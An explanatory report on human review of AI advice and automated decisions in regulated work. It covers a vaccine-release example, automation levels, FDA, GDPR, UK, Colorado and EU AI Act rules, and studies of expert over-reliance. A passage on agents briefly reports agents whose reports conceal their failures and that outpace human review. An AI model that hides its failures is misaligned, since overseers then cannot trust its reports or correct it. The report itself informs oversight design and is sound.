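# AI advice and AI decisions in regulated work: human review, over-reliance and the capture of expert judgement

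## Decision aids, decision partners and automated decisions

The law leaves many decisions to qualified people. A doctor makes the diagnosis, and a quality reviewer at a drug plant releases the batch. Such work is a regulated operation, meaning that law or a regulator sets who may decide, what evidence they must use and what record they must keep. AI systems now give advice in this work, and in some of it they make the decision. Advice and decisions can be hard to tell apart, because the same software can provide either and an organisation can call an arrangement advice even when the person receiving it adds almost nothing.

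To illustrate the differences, suppose a plant ships 12,000 doses of a vaccine that has to stay between 2 and 8 °C. The cooling fails on the way, and a temperature logger in the load records nine hours above 8 °C, with a peak of 14 °C. The shipment waits at a depot while a quality reviewer at the plant decides whether to release it, reject it, or send samples to the laboratory for a two-week retest. Weakened doses look the same as good ones, so a wrong release would leave people unprotected without anyone noticing. A wrong rejection would destroy good vaccine that clinics are waiting for. An AI system has processed the logger data and recommends release.

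### One shipment, three arrangements

Suppose the AI is a decision aid, meaning it supplies information or a recommendation while a person makes the decision. The reviewer opens the case and asks how much strength this vaccine loses in nine hours at that temperature. The system looks up the stability data (measurements of how fast the product weakens when warm), estimates the loss and recommends release. She can open the logger file and the stability data herself. The doses stay where they are until she changes their status in the warehouse system, so they are not released if she does nothing.

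As a decision partner, the AI takes part in the reasoning by proposing, objecting and revising, while the reviewer keeps formal authority. Suppose a reviewer suspects that a temperature logger in a vaccine shipment read too warm because it lay against the door. The system points out that a second logger, in the middle of the pallet, recorded almost the same curve. It also finds an earlier three-hour stop on an airport apron that nobody had counted, and it changes its recommendation to a retest. The reviewer can still refuse, but she is now judging the vaccine's total time out of the cold, a question the system helped frame, and she has some of the evidence only because the system searched for it.

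Railway operators are exploring a similar, joint way of rescheduling delayed trains, which Mussi, Metelli and colleagues (2025) describe in *Human-AI interaction in safety-critical network infrastructures*. An assistant explores alternatives or checks the dispatcher's plan, and the dispatcher checks the assistant's plans against priorities and context that the system lacks. They add that there are still few real examples of people and AI learning from each other in this way. The role that designers give a model can also affect how well it performs. *Who Does What?* (2026), a comparison of roles for language models in human decisions, found that the popular "role taker" design, which gives the model considerable control, detected a smaller share of true cases than other designs.

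An automated decision takes effect without meaningful human involvement. The system processes the logger data, estimates the loss and marks the shipment as released, and the truck leaves. People framed the question months earlier, when they set the limits that the system applies. Nobody looks at the evidence on this shipment unless something prompts them to open the log. Someone can stop the release only if they object early enough. For power grids, Mussi and colleagues define a "last time to decide", which is the deadline minus the time an action needs to take effect. If the truck leaves at six and the depot needs an hour to pull a pallet, an objection has to arrive by five, and after six the plant can only recall the doses.

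### In, on and over the loop

Engineers and regulators usually describe such arrangements by where the person stands relative to a loop, the cycle in which a system takes in data, decides and acts. Darapaneni, Padmaja and Chaithra (2026) give the common definitions in *Data Governance for Generative and Agentic AI*. A human in the loop approves each decision before it takes effect, a human on the loop monitors the system and steps in on exceptions, and a human over the loop sets the objectives and reviews results in bulk. Approval turns into rubber-stamping when volume is high, bulk review catches harm to an individual late, and monitoring depends on attention that fades. Cummings (2014) reports in *Man versus Machine or Man + Machine?* that people find it very hard to stay focused for more than 20 to 30 minutes.

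At the vaccine plant, a reviewer in the loop has to sign before the shipment moves. If the reviewer is on the loop, the system releases the shipment at five o'clock unless she objects. The head of quality, who is over the loop, sets the limits, such as no automatic release above 15 °C, and reads a monthly table of releases and complaints.

Baum and Laux (2026), in *Constitutive vs. Corrective*, argue that a person "in the loop" and a person "on the loop" have different causal roles. The process cannot produce a decision without the person in the loop, whereas a person on the loop can prevent or change a result that the process would otherwise produce. If the reviewer is ill and nobody covers for her, a shipment waits if her role is in the loop but leaves if it is on the loop. The length of the delay before review does not matter. A weekly review can still change the decision about a shipment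 if it happens before the doses leave, but a review five minutes after they leave can only change later decisions.

Large organisations often combine the positions. *Keeping an Eye on AI* (2026), a framework for human oversight, gives the example of a hospital where a radiologist overrides a single wrong output, a clinical safety officer looks for patterns across many outputs, and a governance committee restricts the AI to certain groups of patients.

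The terms for human involvement are not fully settled. *A Decoupled Human-in-the-Loop System for Controlled Autonomy in Agentic Workflows* (2026) and *Automating Document Intelligence in Statutory City Planning* (2026) both use "human in the loop" for an AI that does the work and passes exceptions to a person, and "AI in the loop" for a person who decides with an AI's help. In *Singapore’s AI Governance Framework* (2019), "over the loop" means that people keep partial control and can adjust the system's parameters. A supplier's promise of a human in the loop therefore means little unless the contract names who must act before a decision takes effect. Nearly everyone interviewed for *Generative AI for trustworthy systems* (2026) agreed that a human in the loop is today's default, and many expected a shift to "on the loop". One interviewee, speaking of the energy industry, wanted to "incrementally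 release the human" as confidence in the system grew.

### Ten levels and four functions

The standard scale for these arrangements comes from Sheridan and Verplank's *Human and Computer Control of Undersea Teleoperators* (1978), a study of remotely controlled undersea vehicles and their mechanical arms, which a human operator supervises while a computer does part of the job. The scale's ten levels of automation run from a computer that gives no help to one that ignores the operator. The table paraphrases the version Cummings reprints and shows the vaccine case alongside it.

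| Level | What the computer does | The vaccine shipment |
|---|---|---|
| 1 | Gives no help | The reviewer studies the logger curve and works out the loss of strength by hand |
| 2 | Lists every option | The screen shows release, retest and reject |
| 3 | Narrows the list | The screen shows release and retest only |
| 4 | Recommends one option | The system recommends release |
| 5 | Carries out its recommendation once a person approves | The reviewer clicks "approve" and the system releases the doses |
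| 6 | Gives a person limited time to veto, then acts | The system releases the doses at five unless she objects |
| 7 | Acts, then always informs a person | The system releases the doses and sends her a notice |
| 8 | Acts, and informs a person who asks | She learns of the release if she looks it up |
| 9 | Acts, and itself determines whether to inform anyone | She hears only of releases that the system classes as unusual |
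| 10 | Decides and acts without regard to people | The system releases the doses and she has no way to intervene |

On the levels-of-automation scale, a decision aid sits at level 4, and decisions are automated from level 7 upwards. Baum and Laux point out that the step from level 5 to level 6 looks like any other, although it is where the system stops needing a person's approval and acts unless someone vetoes it. Level 6 could count as either a decision aid or an automated decision, depending on whether anyone really looks at the case before the deadline. The decision partner has no level because the scale ranks who holds authority, and Cummings notes the criticism that such scales neglect collaboration. She adds that the levels were not intended as rigid design criteria, but they gave engineers a language for comparing designs.

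A single level for a whole system also doesn't show how its functions differ. Parasuraman, Sheridan and Wickens (2000), in *A model for types and levels of human interaction with automation*, therefore assign separate levels to four functions: gathering information, analysing it, choosing an action and carrying it out. In the decision-aid version of the vaccine case, gathering and analysis are highly automated, because the loggers upload their own readings and software estimates the loss of strength. Choosing is at level 4, and acting is at level 1 because the reviewer changes the shipment's status by hand. In the automated version, all four functions are at level 7 or above.

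The split exposes a weakness in the decision aid. The plant can truthfully claim that its AI only recommends, but the reviewer bases her choice on evidence that software has collected and interpreted. If the software never fetched the record of the airport stop, she cannot tell from her screen that it is missing.

### From risk scores to agents

The AI systems that reviewers face in late 2026 do more than the decision tools of 2020. Mitchell, Ghosh and Passi (2026) explain in *AI Agents Push Humans Out of the Loop* that the overseer of an older tool judged one output, such as a prediction or a risk score. Current systems are agents that plan, use other software and carry out many steps without a person directing each one. The strongest can complete programming tasks that would take a skilled person a day or longer.

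With access to the plant's systems, such an agent could fetch both logger files and the stability data, write to the carrier about the airport stop, compare the case with earlier ones and draft the report that the reviewer signs. It could also release the shipment. The same agent can therefore work at almost any of the ten levels, depending on the permissions the plant grants it.

Agents also make the reviewer's job harder. Mitchell and colleagues describe agents that produce intermediate steps faster than anyone can meaningfully review them, and agents whose reports conceal their failures. A reviewer given a score in 2020 had to assemble the rest of the case herself, but now she may be checking a complete and fluent file written entirely by an agent.

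### When "a human decides" is true and empty

Darapaneni and colleagues imagine a loan company where an AI agent proposes reminders, restructurings and account freezes, and one person reviews about three hundred proposals a day. In an eight-hour day without breaks, that leaves 96 seconds for each. The reviewer approves every freeze, so it is formally true that a human decided, but 96 seconds may be too short to discover that a proposal rests on a bad inference.

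The gate explains how both can be true. Nothing happens until the reviewer clicks, but the reviewer can click without exercising any judgement. Baum and Laux conclude that someone who must approve every decision and does so by rote is in the loop without being an overseer. *What UI Design Can Do For "Good" Oversight Work* (2026) takes the same view of gates that people pass routinely. A steady flow of requests also tends to make approval routine. Mitchell and colleagues use the term "approval fatigue" for what happens when users who must approve prompt after prompt stop paying close attention to what they approve. The *International AI Safety Report 2026* (2026) warns more generally of automation bias, the tendency to accept an automated system's suggestion, or the absence of one, instead of checking for oneself.

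Reviewers face another problem besides time pressure. *The Illusion of Opting in AI-Mediated Consequential Decisions* (2026) argues that a system can shape a person's judgement by shifting their attention and confidence, while that person stays responsible on paper. This can happen at the vaccine plant without anyone acting in bad faith. A screen that prompts the reviewer to check whether the estimated loss of strength is within limits has already drawn her attention away from whether the logger was in the right place. If she can agree with one click, but disagreeing means writing a justification and missing the truck, she has a strong reason not to use her power to stop the release.

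A high rate of agreement with an AI does not prove that a reviewer approves its recommendations without checking them, because the AI may usually be right. Suppose it is right about 95 shipments in 100. A reviewer who approves all 100 recommendations gets 95 right, the same as the AI alone. If she overrides three, her rate of agreement is 97 per cent whether or not the overrides are correct. She gets 98 right if all three were AI errors and she picks the correct course instead, but only 92 if the AI was right about all three.

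The two outcomes differ in how often the reviewer followed wrong AI advice (over-reliance) or rejected correct AI advice (under-reliance). The reviewer who reached 98 still over-relied twice, while the one who ended at 92 over-relied five times and under-relied three times.

Counting these errors requires ground truth, the correct answer or later outcome against which to score a decision. For the vaccine, a laboratory measurement of the doses' strength comes close, but the plant gets one only when somebody orders a retest. Without a retest, the plant may never learn whether the doses it released were weak, and it cannot find out whether a rejected shipment was sound once it has destroyed it. A plant that retests only doubtful shipments will therefore know least about the cases in which the reviewer and the AI agreed at once.

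The reviewer's best chance of catching an AI error may be her tacit knowledge, which is what an expert can do or recognise but cannot fully put into words. After seeing hundreds of logger curves, she may see that one looks wrong before she can say why. Perhaps the temperature climbs too fast for a full pallet, as it would if someone had lifted the logger out of the box. She cannot notice this if the screen shows only the peak temperature, the number of hours and a recommendation, so it needs to show the curve as well.

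## Where the law separates advising from deciding

In several legal systems, different rules apply depending on whether a reviewer studies the temperature curve or only clicks "approve", even though both leave the same signature. Lawmakers have drawn the line in different places. For medical software in the United States, it depends on what the maker designed the software to let a doctor do. In European and British data law, it depends mostly on what the person actually contributed. Under Colorado's new rules, the starting point is what the person saw, and the organisation has to prove the rest.

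### Medical software in the United States

The Food and Drug Administration (FDA) regulates medical devices, and software can be a device. In 2016 Congress exempted some of the software that advises clinicians, by adding section 520(o)(1)(E) to the Federal Food, Drug, and Cosmetic Act. The law firm Covington sets out the four criteria. Software is exempt only if it meets all of them:

1. Its purpose is not to acquire, process or analyse a medical image, a signal from an in vitro diagnostic device (one that tests samples such as blood), or a pattern or signal from a signal acquisition system, such as a heart monitor.
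2. Its purpose is to display, analyse or print medical information about a patient, or other medical information.
3. Its purpose is to support or provide recommendations to a healthcare professional about preventing, diagnosing or treating a disease or condition.
4. Its purpose is to let that professional independently review the basis for the recommendations, so that the maker does not intend them to be the professional's primary ground for a diagnosis or treatment decision about an individual patient.

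The FDA's guidance *Clinical Decision Support Software* (2026) explains how the agency reads these criteria. It replaced a 2022 version that many developers disliked, partly because the FDA had read the plural "recommendations" in criterion 3 to mean that software must offer a list of options. A program that named one drug fell outside the exemption even if only one drug was suitable. Under the January 2026 guidance, the FDA uses "enforcement discretion" when only one recommendation is clinically appropriate and the software meets the other criteria. The agency does not intend to enforce the device rules against such software, which may still legally be a device.

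Lawyers disagree about how large this change is. Cooley's *Automation Bias and Clinical Practice*, a note by another law firm, treats it as a significant departure that allows software with a single recommendation to qualify as exempt. Covington says the FDA has kept its old interpretation of the statute and only promised restraint. If Covington is right, a developer has less security than the headline suggests, because the agency can withdraw that promise without any change in the law. The guidance also leaves open how a developer should establish that only one recommendation is appropriate.

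The 2022 version of the FDA's guidance excluded software for urgent decisions under criterion 3. The agency now relies mainly on criterion 4, reasoning that a clinician in a hurry may be unable to review the basis for a recommendation, and it will also weigh the software's level of automation. The National Law Review found at least one passage that still puts the exclusion under criterion 3, perhaps by oversight. Under either criterion, as Arnall Golden Gregory's *(Don’t Fear) the Regulator* notes, software for time-critical decisions remains a regulated device. Covington finds no general account of when a decision becomes time-critical, though Cooley reports an example in which clinicians must respond within 24 hours.

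The FDA's warning about automation bias has also moved to criterion 4. Cooley objects that the agency still supports the warning with a single 2004 article, published by an aeronautics institute before smartphones were common. This criticism of the citation is fair, but later experiments have also found experts following wrong advice.

Suppose a doctor sees a patient with high blood pressure at a routine appointment. The software reads the patient's kidney results, allergies and current medicines from the record, recommends one drug, and shows the guideline and facts behind the recommendation. It handles medical information, analyses no image or signal, and advises a professional who has time to check its reasons. If the patient's history rules out every other drug, the single recommendation should fall under the FDA's promise of restraint. If several drugs would be suitable, the developer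 is safer listing them. A version of the software that interprets the patient's heart trace would be a device. The same company's program for spotting sepsis on a hospital ward would also be a device, because the staff have to act quickly.

The four criteria concern the software's purpose, so an exempt program does not become a device just because a doctor accepts every recommendation unread. The exemption requires an opportunity to review, whether or not anyone uses it. Covington adds that the guidance does not address AI as such, which leaves developers of medical chatbots for clinicians unsure how it applies to them. A language model can produce a fluent justification for almost any recommendation, and the FDA has not explained when such a justification would count as the "basis" that a doctor must be able to review.

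### European data law and the SCHUFA score

Article 22 of the General Data Protection Regulation (GDPR), the European Union's main data law, gives people the right not to be subject to a decision "based solely on automated processing" if it has legal or similarly significant effects on them. Automated processing includes profiling, the use of personal data to evaluate or predict something about a person, such as whether they will repay a debt.

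An organisation may still make such a decision if it is necessary for a contract with the person, if EU or national law authorises it, or if the person has explicitly consented. When relying on contract or consent, the organisation must at least let the person obtain human intervention, express their point of view and contest the decision. Stricter conditions apply to sensitive data, such as data about health.

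Under guidelines that Europe's data protection authorities finalised in 2018, a company cannot get around the word "solely" by adding a token human review between the software and the outcome. The reviewer must have the authority and competence to change the decision, and should consider all the relevant data.

The Court of Justice of the European Union considered a different argument for avoiding the rules in the SCHUFA case, C-634/21, decided in December 2023. SCHUFA is a German credit agency that calculates the probability that a person will meet their payments and supplies this score to lenders. A lender turned down an applicant, known in the case as OQ, who then asked SCHUFA for information about the data and the calculation. SCHUFA disclosed the score and described its method in general terms, but kept the weighting of the factors secret. It argued that it only supplied information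 and that the lenders made the decisions.

The Court disagreed, interpreting "decision" broadly enough to include the calculation of a score. The calculation was automated profiling, and it affected the applicant significantly, since the German court had found that a poor score led banks to refuse a loan in almost all cases. The agency's score is therefore itself an automated decision when a third party "draws strongly" on it to establish, carry out or end a contract with the person.

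The Court was worried that treating the score as mere preparation would leave a gap in the applicant's protection. SCHUFA would escape Article 22 by leaving the last step to the bank, and the bank could hardly explain the score because it would not usually know how SCHUFA had produced it. The Court also read Article 22 as a prohibition in principle, which applies even if the person does not invoke it.

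### The UK's permission with safeguards

The UK kept the GDPR when it left the EU, but the Data (Use and Access) Act 2025 replaced Article 22 with Articles 22A to 22D, which have been in force since February 2026.

Under Article 22A, a decision is based solely on automated processing if there is "no meaningful human involvement" in taking it. Anyone assessing whether human involvement is meaningful must consider, among other things, how far profiling produced the decision. A decision is "significant" if it has a legal or similarly significant effect on the person.

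Under Article 22B, organisations may use sensitive data in significant automated decisions only under conditions such as explicit consent. The article also bars any significant automated decision that relies on "recognised legitimate interests", a new legal ground for processing data. Organisations may make other significant automated decisions if they have a lawful basis for using the data and provide the safeguards in Article 22C. They must tell the person about the decision and enable them to make representations, obtain human intervention and contest the result. Article 22D lets the government specify by regulation what does or does not count as meaningful human involvement.

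UK law therefore reverses the EU's default. A British lender that uses no sensitive data can automate its refusals if it provides the safeguards, whereas an EU lender can do so only under one of the three exceptions.

The Information Commissioner's Office, the UK data regulator, explained meaningful involvement in its *Guidance on AI and Data Protection*, which predates the new articles. Under the guidance, reviewers must check the system's recommendation rather than apply it routinely. They must be actively involved and have the authority and competence to go against the system. They must also weigh and interpret the recommendation, consider all the available input data and take account of other factors. Even a conscientious reviewer would struggle to meet this standard if they could see only a score, because they would have nothing to weigh it against.

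### Tameside and the official who relies on AI

British public officials also have an older duty, unrelated to personal data, to inform themselves before making a decision. In 1976 the education secretary ordered Tameside council to carry out its previous leaders' plan to abolish selective grammar schools. The House of Lords held the order unlawful. Lord Diplock said the test was whether the minister had asked himself "the right question" and taken reasonable steps to get the information needed to answer it. Lawyers call this the Tameside duty.

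The argument for applying the duty of reasonable inquiry to AI advice is that an official who acts on a recommendation still makes the decision, and so still has to make reasonable inquiries. Suppose a council officer runs a hardship fund and an AI system recommends refusing a claimant because her income is too high. If the system counted a payment that has since stopped, and a letter in the file shows this, an officer who read only the recommendation may have decided without information that any reasonable officer would have looked for. The officer may also need to know whether the system suits this kind of claim and how often it gets such claims wrong.

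However, officials do not have to read everything themselves. Ministers have long relied on summaries by civil servants. Courts largely let officials decide how much to inquire, and intervene only when no reasonable authority could have thought the inquiry sufficient. A council could argue that relying on a well-tested AI system is as reasonable as relying on a junior colleague.

The strongest support for the argument comes from equality law. In 2020 the Court of Appeal ruled against South Wales Police in a case brought by Edward Bridges, a civil liberties campaigner, over the force's use of live facial recognition. The force had never tried to satisfy itself that the software was free of racial or sex bias, and the court held that the supplier's wish to protect trade secrets did not excuse this. The ruling rested on the statutory equality duty rather than on Tameside, but the court refused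 to let a public body take a supplier's software on trust, and the same reasoning would fit a duty to inquire.

### Colorado's presumption

Colorado's Automated Decision-Making Technology Act takes effect on January 1, 2027. *A view from DC* (Zweifel-Keegan, 2026) explains that the act covers technology whose output helps to "make, guide or assist" a consequential decision about a person, in fields that include employment, lending, housing and healthcare. The people it protects include job applicants.

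The technology must also "materially influence" the decision. The Colorado Department of Law's *Notice of Proposed Rulemaking* (2026) gives the statutory definition. The output must be a "non-de minimis factor", meaning more than a trivial one, and must affect the outcome, for example by scoring, ranking or recommending.

An employer could dispute both parts in every case, since nobody can observe a recruiter's reasoning. The state attorney general therefore adopted rules on November 19, 2026 that begin with a presumption. *Human in the Loop Just Became a Burden of Proof* (Staney, 2026), a newsletter article for recruiters, quotes Rule 6.2. An output about a person, such as a score or recommendation, is "presumed to Materially Influence" the decision if the deployer, which in hiring is the employer, reviewed it "before or during the decision-making process".

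An employer can rebut the presumption with evidence about the person who decided. According to Staney, the employer can show, for example, that this person independently reviewed substantial information other than the AI output, had enough time and authority to do so, and had expertise in the subject. A decision that went against the output is also relevant evidence.

Under the rules, a hiring manager who reviews work samples and interviews each candidate still faces the presumption if they also see the candidates' AI scores. The manager can probably rebut it with evidence of that review, but a manager who simply hires the top name on a ranked list cannot.

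The drafts were narrower in one respect. The Department of Law's August proposal applied the presumption only when the output was also "consistent with the outcome" of the decision. Staney quotes no such condition from the adopted text, which treats a decision against the output as evidence to rebut the presumption. This affects the burden of proof, because an employer who had rejected the AI's advice faced no presumption under the draft but may have to produce rebuttal evidence under the rule as Staney quotes it.

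If the employer rebuts the presumption, the Act does not cover the decision. If the Act applies, a rejected candidate must receive a disclosure explaining the tool's role within 30 days. The candidate can ask for a human review, which the employer must finish within 45 days. AI "may not assist" in that review. The presumption determines only whether these duties apply, and failing to rebut it is not itself discrimination.

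The rules had been adopted but were not yet final in early December. Staney reports that a court order has paused enforcement until two weeks after a ruling in a challenge by the AI company xAI. Only the attorney general can enforce the Act, and a business has 60 days to cure a violation.

The Act does not cover tools that individuals use solely to summarise, organise, translate, draft, route or present information for human review. This exclusion could matter more as AI agents spread. A summary that leaves out a candidate's best job could influence a recruiter as much as a low score would, but the recruiter's employer has no duties under the Act for using a tool that only summarises.

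### Human oversight in the EU AI Act

The EU AI Act classifies AI systems rather than sorting decisions into automated and human ones. If a system is high-risk, Article 14 requires its provider, usually the company that develops it, to design it so that people can effectively oversee it while it is in use. Oversight is meant to prevent or minimise risks to health, safety and fundamental rights, including risks from foreseeable misuse. Oversight measures must suit the risk, the system's autonomy and the context. The provider can build them into the system or specify them for the deployer to put in place.

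The people in charge of oversight must be able, as far as is appropriate and proportionate, to:

- understand the system's capacities and limitations and monitor its operation, so that they can detect and deal with anomalies;
- remain aware of automation bias, particularly when the system provides information or recommendations for decisions;
- interpret the output correctly;
- decide not to use the system in a particular situation, or disregard, override or reverse its output;
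- intervene in its operation or stop it safely, with a "stop" button or a similar procedure.

For remote biometric identification, such as picking a face out of a crowd, the law also requires at least two competent people to confirm a match separately before anyone acts on it. It allows exceptions in policing, migration and border control. Article 26 requires the deployer to assign oversight to people with the necessary competence, training and authority.

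None of this applies yet, because Regulation (EU) 2026/1744, the Digital Omnibus on AI, postponed the rules for high-risk systems. The European Parliament's *AI Act* (2025), a timeline that its research service updated in October 2026, lists the new dates. The rules will apply from 2 December 2027 to the uses in Annex III, which include hiring and credit scoring, and from 2 August 2028 to AI inside the regulated products that Annex I covers, such as medical devices. The original dates were August 2026 and August 2027.

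One reason for the delay was a lack of technical standards. A provider that follows an official harmonised standard is presumed to comply with the law. Europe's standards bodies missed deadlines in April and August 2025, and by October 2026 they had published only one of the standards for high-risk systems, on quality management. So providers still have no official standard for "effective" oversight. *A Frozen Clock and a Frozen Problem* (Raposo, 2026) complains that the changes are more cosmetic than real and only give the EU more time.

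### A loan officer who follows the score 98% of the time

Suppose a private bank buys credit scores from an agency. A loan officer sees each applicant's score before deciding. She has full authority to depart from it, but she follows it in 980 of 1,000 applications.

The 98% figure could come from a careful officer or a hurried one. The careful officer reads the payslips and bank statements, spends twenty minutes on each case, and usually finds that the score was right. The hurried officer spends a minute on each case and departs from the score only when a branch manager asks for a favour. The table shows how the law in each place would probably treat these two ways of working. It includes California, whose rules on automated decisions take effect on the same day as Colorado's Act.

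| Test | The careful officer | The hurried officer |
|---|---|---|
| GDPR Article 22 | The bank's decision is human, but the agency's score may still be an automated decision | Automated, and unlawful without an exception |
| UK Articles 22A to 22D | Meaningful involvement, so the articles do not apply | Automated, and lawful with safeguards if no sensitive data is involved |
| Tameside duty | Does not apply to a private bank | Does not apply to a private bank |
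| Colorado | Presumed influence, which the bank can rebut if it has evidence | The Act applies |
| California | Human involvement, so the rules do not apply | The rules apply, if state privacy law covers the bank and its data |
| EU AI Act | The scoring system is high-risk from December 2027 | The scoring system is high-risk from December 2027 |

The careful officer's position is least certain under the GDPR. SCHUFA concerns how strongly the lender draws on the score, and the Court set no percentage. The finding in SCHUFA was that a poor score nearly always led to refusal, so a court would want to know the officer's refusal rate among low scorers, which can differ from her 98% overall agreement with the score. Suppose 200 of the 1,000 applicants have scores below the bank's cut-off. If all 20 departures are loans to people in that group, she refuses 180 of the 200, or 90%. If all 20 are refusals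 of people with good scores, she refuses all 200. The court would then want to know whether the score or her own reading of the file caused those refusals.

The source of the score also matters. If the bank calculated the score itself, there would be no gap between two companies, and the case would depend on whether the officer's involvement was real. UK courts may take SCHUFA into account but need not follow it, because the Court decided it after the UK had left the EU's legal order. It is therefore unclear whether a British court would treat an agency's score as the decision.

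California and Colorado law can treat the same officer differently. Zweifel-Keegan explains that California's rules apply only if the technology substantially replaces human decision-making. A human is involved if they know how to interpret and use the output, review and analyse it along with any other relevant information, and have the authority to make or change the decision. The careful officer meets all three conditions. In Colorado, the bank must first rebut a presumption against it, and it may lose a case it deserves to win if the careful officer keeps no notes. Lenders there must also consider a separate provision, listed in IRMI's summary of deployers' duties, for creditors that already send applicants a legally required notice.

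Under the AI Act, a system for assessing people's creditworthiness is high-risk however often the officer follows its advice. A 98% agreement rate might prompt the bank to check whether its human oversight works, but Article 14 sets no threshold for agreement.

If the lender were a council, the Tameside duty would apply to its officer whether or not the decision counted as automated. The vaccine shipment falls outside the data laws because releasing it is not a decision about a person. The FDA's exemption does not apply either, because the software advises a quality reviewer about a product, not a clinician about a patient's care. The rules on drug production determine who may release a batch.

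### Review on paper

Critics argue that tests of this kind reward the appearance of review. Ben Green's *The Flaws of Policies Requiring Human Oversight of Government Algorithms* (2022) examines 41 such policies and finds that people are largely unable to perform the oversight expected of them. The policies may then do harm by making a flawed system look safe and shifting blame to the employee who signs off.

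The loan officer's bank, for example, could add a short training course, a screen that stays open for at least five minutes and a required field for the officer's reasons. It would then have some evidence of competence, time and independent analysis, even if the officer made the same decisions as before. None of the tests depends on whether review makes decisions more accurate. Colorado's list even treats a departure from the AI's output as evidence for the employer, whether or not the departure was correct.

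Business groups have the opposite complaint, that honest reviewers get no credit. Writing for the US Chamber of Commerce, Crenshaw (2026) objected to the October draft of the Colorado rules in *Comments on the Interim Draft Rules Implementing the Automated Decision-Making Technology Act*. Under that draft, a trained reviewer who independently reached the same conclusion as an accurate tool triggered the presumption because the two agreed. Crenshaw argued that this confuses correlation with causation, and warned that it would weaken the incentive to have people review decisions at all. The logic is sound, but a careful officer who keeps records can rebut the presumption.

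Those records are also the best reply to criticism like Green's. If an organisation need only claim that a human decided, a rejected applicant has almost nothing to challenge. If it must show what the person examined and for how long, a court can compare the claim with the evidence. A bank that claims a thorough review will have trouble defending that claim if its logs show that the officer opened the payslips for four seconds. Contestability's *Making review rights usable*, a comment that the graduate student Kerry Thornhill filed on the Colorado rules, asks for records of what human reviewers considered. Few such records exist in recruitment. Staney admits that managers there have tracked how fast recruiters decide but never how they reach their decisions.

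The reply depends on reliable records. Opening a document does not prove that anyone read it, and an AI agent can now write a plausible paragraph of reasons for the reviewer to sign. A time-stamped judgement made before the reviewer sees the AI's output is harder to fake, and it shows what the person thought without the AI. In August the Colorado Department of Law offered two versions of its test for comment, and one listed as rebuttal evidence that the decision-maker had "recorded an independent judgment" before seeing the AI's output. The other version did not mention this, and by Crenshaw's account the department took that version forward.

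## Why experts follow wrong advice

Seeing an AI's output can change what a reviewer thinks, so a judgement recorded beforehand is useful evidence. In experiments, doctors and data analysts have often adopted AI advice that was wrong or chosen by a coin flip, although they were free to reject it.

### From advice to acceptance

Suppose the AI at the vaccine plant looks up stability data for an older formulation and wrongly recommends release. The reviewer reads the recommendation, with its estimated 2% loss of strength, before she has formed her own view, so 2% becomes her starting point. Psychologists call this anchoring, the tendency to adjust a number or proposal seen first instead of starting afresh. Amos Tversky and Daniel Kahneman described the effect in 1974, and KIberblick's *Fachleute folgen dem Agenten, ohne es zu merken* (2026) gives the example of a meeting in which the first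 estimate pulls the others towards it.

Experience doesn't reliably prevent anchoring. The Transmitter, a neuroscience news site, describes an experiment in which researchers gave estate agents and undergraduates property listings with manipulated prices. The agents had seven to nine years of experience on average, yet the prices influenced them as much as the students. The students admitted this influence, while the agents largely denied it and said they had relied on the property's features and their own professional judgement.

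The vaccine reviewer could still catch the mistake by opening the stability study. But if a full check takes 20 minutes and the system is right 95 times in 100, she will spend almost seven hours on checks for every error she finds. If the plant then buys a system that is right 99 times in 100, that rises to about 33 hours. Every correct recommendation also gives her another reason to expect the next one to be correct. Her vigilance therefore tends to fall as the system improves, and she accepts the wrong recommendation, which looks no different on the screen from the hundreds of right ones before it.

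Language models may make checking harder still. A radiologist can check a mark on an image at a glance, but checking a diagnosis in fluent prose may take much the same reasoning as reaching one independently. Sánchez (2026) proposes this hypothesis in *Augmentation or erosion?*, a review of AI in clinical reasoning. No trial has tested it.

Automation bias may depend less on the advice coming from a machine than its name implies. Sánchez cites an experiment in which physicians received the same incorrect advice, labelled as coming from either an AI system or a human expert. The advice reduced their accuracy by a similar amount under both labels.

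### Wrong suggestions and missing warnings

An expert makes an error of commission by following a wrong suggestion, as the vaccine reviewer would if she released weak doses because the AI recommended it. An error of omission is missing something because the system did not flag it. She would make one if she overlooked the three hours on the airport apron because no warning appeared.

Breast screening provides some evidence of omission errors, in which experts miss what the AI fails to flag. In an eye-tracking study that Sánchez reviews, ten readers from Britain's National Health Service interpreted 60 examinations with and without AI prompts. On the cases where the AI missed a cancer, the readers' median sensitivity (the share of cancers they found) was 71% without the AI and 39% with it. The study was small and deliberately included many AI errors, so the size of the drop may not carry over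 to a clinic. The Transmitter describes a similar result for computer-aided detection. Of 50 professional mammography readers, the six most skilled became significantly worse at finding difficult cancers when they used it.

Errors of omission are harder to guard against. A wrong suggestion gives the reviewer something to examine, but to catch a missing warning, she has to search the whole case as if she had no AI, which uses up the time the AI was supposed to save.

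### Two rates that measure reliance

Researchers measure reliance with two rates. The over-reliance rate is the share of the AI's wrong recommendations that the reviewer follows. The under-reliance rate is the share of its correct recommendations that the reviewer rejects. To include errors of omission, researchers have to count each case where the system flags nothing as a recommendation that there is nothing to find.

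The rate at which a reviewer agrees with the AI mixes the two together. If *p* is the share of recommendations that are right, *o* the over-reliance rate and *u* the under-reliance rate, then:

agreement = *p* × (1 − *u*) + (1 − *p*) × *o*

Suppose the AI is right about 900 of 1,000 shipments. A perfect reviewer follows those 900 recommendations and rejects the other 100, so she agrees with the AI 90% of the time. A careless colleague approves nine recommendations in ten without reading any. He follows 810 of the right ones and 90 of the wrong ones, so he also agrees 90% of the time. But his over-reliance rate, the share of wrong recommendations he follows, is 90%, while hers is zero.

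Even the over-reliance rate can overstate the AI's influence, because some reviewers would have made the same mistake without any advice. To find out whether the AI caused an error, researchers need to know what the reviewer thought before seeing the advice.

### Radiologists and a simulated AI

The best-known experiment on experts and wrong AI advice predates the current generation of language models. In 2023 Thomas Dratsch and colleagues asked 27 radiologists to read 50 mammograms and assign each a BI-RADS category, the standard scale for how suspicious a mammogram looks. A suggested category accompanied each image. The radiologists believed that it came from a new AI product, but the researchers had chosen it themselves. In the first ten cases the suggestion was always right, which gave the radiologists a reason to trust it. In the next 40 it was wrong 12 times. Sánchez reports how often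 the radiologists chose the correct category:

| Radiologists' experience | Suggestion right | Suggestion wrong |
|---|---|---|
| Inexperienced | 79.7% | 19.8% |
| Moderately experienced | 81.3% | 24.8% |
| Very experienced | 82.3% | 45.5% |

The three groups performed almost equally well when the suggestions were correct. When the suggestions were wrong, the very experienced radiologists were right more than twice as often as the inexperienced ones, but even the very experienced chose the wrong category in over half the cases.

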